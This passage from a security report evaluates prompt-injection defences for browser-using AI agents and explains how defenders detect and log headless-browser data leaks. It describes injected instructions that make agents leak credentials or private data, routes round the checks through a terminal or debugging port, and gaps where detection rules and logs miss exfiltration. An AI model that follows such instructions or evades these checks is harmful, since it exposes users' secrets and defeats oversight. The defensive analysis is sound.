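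SOPGuard scored perfectly on SOPBench, which tests only leaks between origins. Its attack success rates were high in the new tests because many of the attacks were of kinds it wasn't designed to stop. In one, a private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but stopped it from clicking "Save changes" because the context was untrusted.

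SOPGuard can also interrupt harmless work. In one task, the agent had to take a product name from a deals site and look up the product's usual price on another site. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed none in 21 of them.

Over all the completed tasks, however, SPIDES asked for approval more often than SOPGuard, an average of 1.84 times per task compared with 0.22. The researchers assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request. With real users, some attacks would probably succeed at this step. SPIDES also cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

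With both Opus models, SPIDES completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. With Opus 5.5, this was partly because the provider's safety filters refused some documents containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the documents from the main model.

### Will websites label their pages correctly?

The zero in the SPIDES test depends on correct labels. If a shop marks the hostile review as trusted, the main model reads it and the context stays trusted. SPIDES then allows anything the model does except run code, so the only remaining protection is the model's own resistance to the attack.

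Nikolić and colleagues tested a mistake like this in UCM by leaving the element that contained the attack unmasked. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, still below the 17% for an unprotected agent. They suggest that the warning about malicious content in the agent's instructions still helped. The result comes from one model and 12 attack goals, so it is only weak evidence that labelling mistakes are usually harmless.

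Labelling untrusted content by hand may not take much work. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from pages with the text removed, so that hostile text could not influence it. The model's rules left untrusted content unmasked in none of the element groups compared on Reddit, 5.8% of those on Booking.com and 8.5% of those on GitLab. An attacker only needs to be able to post in one of the missed areas. The model also only had to decide whether content was untrusted. A page's structure would rarely show which companies may receive a customer's card details, so reader labels probably have to come from the operator.

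Zverev and colleagues argue that the labels resemble accessibility information, which websites already commonly provide. But websites often get that information wrong. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected accessibility errors per home page across the top million sites in 2026, up from 51 the year before. Sites also misconfigure security settings. Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026) examined 170,057 content security policies, which sites use to limit the scripts on their pages, and found that 46.8% included a setting that weakens this protection. That share may overstate the problem, because browsers ignore the setting in some newer policies. Still, many operators would probably make mistakes with SPIDES labels too.

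Some websites can already give agents simpler labels through WebMCP, an experimental standard that lets a site offer tools to visiting agents. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends marking tools that return content from users or other outside sources, and tools with serious effects, such as transferring money. Chromium's experimental CDP support passes the first mark to outside programs. But the marks are only hints, and they apply to a whole tool and don't list who may read the data. Separate guidance for agent developers from Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests telling the model never to blindly follow instructions in a tool's output, which again relies on the model to resist them.

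Information-flow control is further along for tools that don't use a browser. Microsoft worked with GitHub to make GitHub's MCP server label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line coding agent can use these labels, but only through an experimental setting that covers selected tools. The labels can be added automatically because GitHub already records whether a repository is private, whereas labelling individual parts of web pages requires more decisions.

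### What happens if the list of trusted sites is wrong?

Leaving a site off the list can expose the user's account there. If a user forgets to list their bank, SPIDES treats everything on the bank's pages as untrusted and readable by everyone. If the recipe blog from the earlier example isn't listed either, a hostile comment could make the agent submit the user's balance in the blog's form. The permitted-flow test would pass because the balance is labeled as readable by everyone. The comment could also make the agent click buttons on the bank's site.

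The user can't make SPIDES work properly on unlabelled sites by changing the list. On a listed site, SPIDES treats unlabelled content as trusted and readable by everyone. If the user listed the bank and it had no labels, the balance would still count as public, although clicks on the bank's site would require a trusted context. If the user listed the blog and it had no labels, SPIDES would treat the hostile comment as the operator's own text.

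Zverev and colleagues suggest starting with a public database of reputable sites. Reputation helps exclude malicious operators, who could mark their own attacks as trusted, but a reputable site may still have incorrect labels. For now, SPIDES seems most practical for a company that runs both the agent and the websites the agent uses. Such a company can label its own pages and keep the list of sites short.

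### Connections that avoid the checks

SPIDES can check only the actions that pass through it. It covers 16 of Playwright's tools, including the two that run code, which it always blocks. It doesn't cover others, such as file upload, so an operator who needs those would have to write rules for them.

An agent with access to a terminal might be able to avoid the checks altogether. If Chrome has an open debugging port, a program started from the terminal could use it to steal session cookies. SPIDES wouldn't stop this, because the program never calls one of its tools. For ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't use developer tools, read local files or change the browser's settings. An operator therefore has to keep CDP out of the agent's reach, for instance by using a pipe instead of a port and running the agent's commands where they can't control Chrome.

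*Agentic AI Defense* (2026), which tracks data between agents, has the same limitation. In its test, one agent passed an untrusted instruction to another. If the message went through the control software, its untrusted label stayed attached and the software blocked the second agent's action. The software did not protect against messages sent another way.

The operating system's kernel can track data that doesn't pass through the browser tools. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* describes Argus, which marks a program when it opens a sensitive file. The mark spreads to files the program writes and to other programs it starts. A marked program can send data only to destinations that follow from the user's request. This can catch a theft through the terminal even if the agent packs the file into an archive first.

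The kernel, however, handles programs and files rather than parts of a web page. The earbuds' price, the hostile review and the card details can all reach Chrome through the same encrypted connection, so an operator would still need labels on the page to tell them apart.

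## How do defenders detect and record browser automation?

A headless browser leaves records on its host machine, on the network, in the agent's software and at the websites it visits. Defenders can recognise automation in these records fairly easily, but leaks are harder to recognise because a test script, a coding agent and malware can all start Chrome with the same options.

### Start-up switches and parent processes

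When a program starts, the operating system can record its command line and its parent process, the program that started it. An automated Chrome might have this command line:

```text
chrome.exe --headless --remote-debugging-port=9222 --user-data-dir=C:\work\test-profile
```

The three switches hide the window, open a debugging port and choose the profile directory. Security teams can search their records for such switches with published detection rules. Some of these rules are written in Sigma, an open format that teams convert into searches for their own logging product.

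Three Sigma rules give higher ratings to more specific combinations of browser switches. *Browser Execution In Headless Mode* (Bencherchali, 2023) requires only the headless switch and rates a match low. *Browser Started with Remote Debugging* (pH-T and Bencherchali, 2022) matches any remote-debugging switch, for a port or a pipe, and rates it medium. *Potential Data Stealing Via Chromium Headless Debugging* (Bencherchali, 2022) requires all three switches together and rates a match high.

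That high rating made more sense in 2022. Harris explains that since Chrome 136, the debugging switches work only with a switch that selects a non-standard data directory. Ordinary headless automation of regular Chrome therefore has to use the combination that the rule rates as most suspicious. An analyst has to check which directory the switch names, because the rule doesn't.

Elastic's *Potential Cookies Theft via Browser Debugging* covers Windows, macOS and Linux, while the Sigma rules cover only Windows. The Elastic rule looks for a debugging switch used with a chosen directory but excludes port 0, which lets Chrome pick a free port. Automation libraries often use port 0, so the exclusion avoids many false alarms, but other rules must detect those sessions.

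A browser's parent process can help to explain why the browser started. Elastic's detection rule *Browser Process Spawned from an Unusual Parent* flags certain Chrome and Edge command lines on Windows, but it excludes some parent processes. These include Windows Explorer, which starts programs when a user clicks them, and any program in the Program Files folders. Node.js normally installs there, so the rule would usually not flag a browser started by an MCP server that runs on Node.js.

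Some rules also look for a web address on the command line. Elastic's *Potential File Download via a Headless Browser* flags a headless browser when a parent process such as PowerShell or Word starts it with an address or similar content. Attackers download files this way because company controls usually trust browsers. *Chromium Browser Headless Execution To Mockbin Like Site* (X__Junior, 2023) looks for the address of mockbin.org, a service that can receive stolen data. An agent normally sends addresses through CDP after Chrome has started, so neither rule would detect a visit like the one to webhook.site in the Antigravity attack.

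Splunk's *Headless Browser Usage* detection requires both the headless switch and a switch that disables graphics acceleration. It is off by default and produces a low risk score instead of a full alert.

| Rule | What it looks for | Rating | Stated false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bencherchali, 2023 | Headless switch | Low | "Unknown" |
| pH-T and Bencherchali, 2022 | Any remote-debugging switch | Medium | "Unknown" |
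| Bencherchali, 2022 | Headless, debugging and directory switches | High | "Unknown" |
| Elastic, cookie theft | Debugging and directory switches, except port 0 | Medium | Development, automated tests, remote support |
| Elastic, unusual parent | Certain command lines from an unexpected parent | High | Automation, monitoring, remote support, security tests |
| Elastic, headless download | Headless switch, web content and a listed parent | High | Page rendering, web tests |
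| Splunk | Headless and graphics switches | Risk score of 20 | Framework testing |

None of these publishers reports a measured detection rate. Splunk lists its rule's tests as passing, which means the search finds a recorded sample. Passing tests don't show how many real thefts the rule would find in a company's logs.

A rule can also flag a leak among so many other alerts that no one notices it. Suppose a company's test servers start headless Chrome 2,000 times a day and one leak occurs in a month. A rule that matches every start would create about 60,000 alerts that month, only one of them for the leak. Elastic's cookie rule runs every five minutes and creates at most 33 alerts per run, and a busy test server could reach that limit.

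Security teams reduce false alerts by adding exceptions for known automation. Elastic advises against basing an exception only on the browser's name or a debugging switch, because malware matches those too. It recommends combining details that recur together, such as the parent program, the full command line, the user and the machine.

The rules also cite entries in ATT&CK, a numbered catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The debugging rules cite MITRE's *Browser Session Hijacking* (2018), T1185, whose examples include Chaes, malware that used Puppeteer to monitor Chrome. Elastic's cookie rule cites MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019), T1539. Rules for headless mode cite the hidden-window technique in MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2020), T1564.003, although that entry doesn't mention headless browsers. These numbers help a team group its alerts, but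 they describe what the rule's author suspected, so a developer's test gets the same number as a theft.

### Access to a browser that is already running

In crossmem's account of a stolen token, a development tool started Chrome, and a different process connected to port 9222 forty minutes later. A rule that detects Chrome starting would have recorded only the development tool. To find the second process, a defender needs a record of connections to the port.

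*Post-breach browser abuse* (Bar Or, Wolfram and Gardener, 2025) gives a Microsoft Defender query that finds programs other than browsers connecting to port 9222, 9223 or 9229 on their own machine. If crossmem's account is accurate, the query would have found the background process. It would also match the agent's own server, and it would produce many harmless results on developers' machines, because 9229 is the usual port for debugging Node.js programs. The query misses debugging through other ports and through pipes, which make no network connection.

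A list of listening ports shows which programs accept connections and from where. A relay that listens on all network interfaces, as OpenClaw's did, would stand out. The list doesn't show what a client did after connecting, and the operating system may not record that either. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Pivot to the Clouds* reported no known Windows event for the use of remote debugging or for reading cookies through it, and suggested that vendors add such events.

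Start-up rules can also miss auto-connect, because the user turns on debugging in a browser that is already running. The user sees a permission dialog and a banner about the connection, but neither gives a security team a central record of it.

Malware can also access a running browser's memory. Bar Or and colleagues offer a query that finds programs that open a browser process with permission to read its memory. The query has no exclusions, so a team would have to filter out programs that do this routinely, probably including some security software.

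MITRE's *Detect browser session hijacking via privilege, handle access, and remote thread into browsers* (2025) looks for a sequence in which a program gains special privileges, opens a browser process, changes it, and then uses the browser to reach internal sites. MITRE suggests linking events that occur within 10 to 20 minutes of each other and exempting legitimate tools, such as the drivers for Selenium, a browser-testing framework. The Hacker News relays advice for detecting the technique that researchers demonstrated in August 2026, which is to watch for signs of one program injecting code into Chrome or Edge.

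An injected instruction on a web page causes none of these events, because the agent leaks the data over the approved connection it already has to Chrome.

### What the network log shows

A proxy log typically records the host, time and size of each connection, and a DNS log records the host names a machine looked up. Because of encryption, neither log usually shows the full URL or what the browser sent.

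The team therefore needs a proxy that decrypts traffic, or a log from the browser itself, to find a suspiciously long address. Request size helps little, because the total size of the cookies in ordinary requests can easily vary by more than the length of a stolen AWS credential.

Unencrypted DNS lookups can reveal more, because a DNS log can record the data that an attacker puts in a host name. Defenders can look for very long names, or for many different names under one domain. If the browser sends its traffic through a proxy, the proxy should look up the names, so a direct lookup from the browser's machine deserves attention.

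A proxy log rarely shows whether the user typed an address, the model chose it or a script in the page requested it. When an agent runs in the user's everyday browser, its requests come from the same program and machine as the user's and carry the same cookies, so the proxy can't distinguish them. An operator can at least separate the agent's traffic from the user's by giving the agent's browser its own machine, container or proxy login.

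This separation makes new destinations easier to judge. An agent that tests one application may contact the same five hosts every day, so a sixth is worth checking. A research agent contacts new hosts all the time, so an alert for each would be useless. Attackers can also use familiar services. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that these give cover because machines on the network probably use them already.

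Detection by upload volume has a similar limit. For Windows, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2025) looks for programs, such as Word, that don't normally use the network but suddenly send far more data than they receive. This test doesn't suit Chrome, which uses the network constantly. Palo Alto Networks' *Massive upload to a rare storage or mail domain* combines volume with an unusual destination, after a 30-day training period. The company rates the alert only "Informational". Splunk's *High Volume of Bytes Out to Url* is off by default, and Splunk warns that legitimate large uploads can trigger it.

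An alert based on data volume might catch an agent that uploads a 10-megabyte customer database, but it would miss one that puts a password in a URL. None of the three publishers gives a measured detection rate.

Data loss prevention software inspects the content itself. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* recommends it for detecting and blocking sensitive data that a browser uploads. But the software has to recognise the data. In the Antigravity attack, Gemini encoded the credentials before sending them, so a search for the original text could have missed them.

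Some evidence exists only at the service that receives the data. MITRE's detection strategy includes audit logs from services such as Microsoft 365, which record when an account uploads or copies a file. These logs help if the company controls the account, but it can't read them if the attacker owns it.

### Tool calls, CDP messages and recordings

The agent's software can record both an action and the text that led to it. A tool-call log lists each tool the model used, with details such as the address it opened or the text it typed. These details matter more than the tool's name because they can contain the stolen data. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry about attacks on AI systems, describes data leaving in a tool's input "as part of a seemingly legitimate action".

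To explain an action, investigators also need a record of the user's request and the pages the model had read. A call that opens evil.io could have come from the user's request, a hostile comment on a page or the model's own mistake. If the log includes the preceding page snapshot, an investigator can check it for such a comment. Many teams don't keep these records. *When your user is an AI agent* says agents' browser sessions are "mostly unobservable" because developers concentrate on getting the agents to work.

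A log of CDP messages contains more detail, including full URLs, redirects and requests from scripts in the page. But the log covers only what passes through the software that records it. If malware opens its own connection to the debugging port and requests the cookies, that request won't appear in the agent's log. Commands that the agent runs in a terminal won't appear either.

A complete CDP log also grows quickly, because one page can trigger hundreds of requests. An operator might keep every navigation, form submission and file transfer but discard records of image requests. This saves space but loses evidence if the agent leaks data through an image URL.

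Defenders can also use session recordings from cloud browser hosts. Cloudflare stores its recordings as structured data instead of video, so software can search them. Its live view also shows the page's network requests and console messages. In April 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard began to list one-off requests for screenshots, PDFs and crawls, including the address of each. Before then, it showed only browser sessions, so an investigator could have missed an address that the agent opened just to take a screenshot.

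Nobody can read all these records for a large fleet, so operators can automate part of the review. Fixed rules work for clear cases, such as a known password in a tool call or a destination outside the task. A second model can judge whether an action fits the user's request. Google's User Alignment Critic does this before the action runs, so it can prevent a leak, whereas a later review can only limit the damage.

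The review should cover the agent's actions as well as its final reply, because checks of the reply missed nearly all the successful attacks in *Silent Egress*. There seems to be no published detection rate for a reviewer with the agent's complete log.

### Secrets inside the logs

A detailed log may contain the data the operator wants to protect. If the agent types a password into a form, the tool-call log can store it in plain text. Network records can include session cookies, and a snapshot of a bank's page includes the balance.

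Cloudflare's recordings include keyboard events, so they may capture a password that a person types during a live session. An operator can check by typing a dummy password into a test session and searching the recording for it.

Pillar Security's *Data Exfiltration via Monitoring / Telemetry* describes monitoring systems as another route for exfiltration. The company recommends limiting what these systems collect, auditing who reads the data and setting alerts for unusual transfers. The agent shouldn't be able to read old logs, because an injected instruction could make it steal passwords recorded during earlier tasks.

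Removing secrets from a log can also remove evidence. If the logging software deletes everything after the host name in each URL, it keeps stolen keys out of the log but also removes the evidence that they were sent. For secrets the operator knows about, the software can instead replace each value with a label such as "AWS key 1", so the log still shows where the key went. This works only if the value appears unchanged, because the software may not recognise or hide a key that the agent has encoded. An operator who needs complete records can keep them for a short time in a separate store that few people can access.

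### What a website can detect

A script in a web page can read a standard property called navigator.webdriver. WebDriver, a standard interface for automating browsers, sets this property to true, according to the web-security company cside.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of evidence that bot-detection services use. Control software can leave traces in the page. The features a browser reports may not match its other properties. The technical characteristics of the network connection vary between programs, and people move a mouse and type with a different rhythm from most software. These signals are unreliable, so their absence doesn't prove that a person is present.

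Even a correct detection result is little help in identifying leaks. The operator of a recipe blog may find out that a visitor is automated but not that the visitor's comment contains someone's bank balance. A bank may detect an agent that its customer has authorised.

Some automated visitors identify themselves. Cloudflare's crawler signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, which lets a site verify where the requests came from and decide whether to accept them. This doesn't help the site identify visitors that don't sign their requests.

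Websites are better placed to notice a stolen session cookie. MITRE's entry on cookie theft recommends looking for sessions that continue from an unusual location or browser without a new login. This check could reveal malware that copies a cookie to another computer, but not an agent that reads the bank's page in the customer's own browser, because neither the location nor the browser changes. The check may also flag a legitimate cloud browser that uses a saved login from a distant data centre.

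### A test run and a leak on the same laptop

Suppose a developer runs tests on a shop application at 14:00. At 15:00, the developer asks a coding agent to add a payment feature, and the agent reads a guide with hidden instructions. As in the Antigravity attack, the agent follows them, reading an AWS key from the project's .env file and opening a URL that contains the key.

Both the test script and the agent's server run in Node.js on Windows. Each starts headless Chrome with a temporary profile and controls it through a pipe. The records might look like this:

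| Record | Test run | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up switches | Headless, debugging pipe, temporary profile | The same |
| Parent process | Node.js in Program Files | The same |
| User | Developer, logged in at the laptop | The same |
| Files | The application reads .env | A terminal command reads .env |
| Network | The local shop page | The guide's site, then a host new to this laptop |
| Upload volume | Small | Small |
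| Tool calls | None, because a script ran the tests | The agent reads the guide, runs the command and opens an address with the key in it |

Bencherchali's high-rated rule would match both browsers, because both have all three switches. Elastic's unusual-parent rule would match neither, because Node.js is in an excluded folder.

The later records also need care when an analyst reads them separately. Applications commonly load keys from .env, so the file record alone proves little. The new host could belong to the payment company. The order of events is much stronger evidence:

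| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:04:10 | Agent's log | Snapshot of the guide, including the hidden instructions |
| 15:04:32 | File record | A terminal command reads .env |
| 15:04:41 | Agent's log | The agent opens an address containing "AWS key 1" |
| 15:04:41 | Proxy log | Chrome connects to the host in that address |

The agent's log shows what the agent tried to send, and the proxy log shows that Chrome contacted the host. To match the records in the two logs reliably, the operator needs accurate clocks and a task number that the agent's software attaches to its entries.

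Elastic's investigation guide for the unusual-parent rule follows much of this path. It advises analysts to compare the process, user session, network connections and files, and to close an alert only if all the available evidence fits one known workflow. If network records are missing, it treats the question as "unresolved, not benign". But the guide focuses mainly on copied browser files, such as the cookie database, and treats a familiar parent process as less suspicious. A hijacked agent has a familiar parent process and may take data from other sources, so the analyst also needs the agent's tool calls.

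The analyst should save evidence before closing the browser, especially if it uses a temporary profile, because the software may delete the profile and its browsing history. If the agent's log is missing, the analyst can still see that something read the key and that Chrome contacted a new host nine seconds later. That doesn't prove the key left the laptop, but it is enough reason to replace the key.
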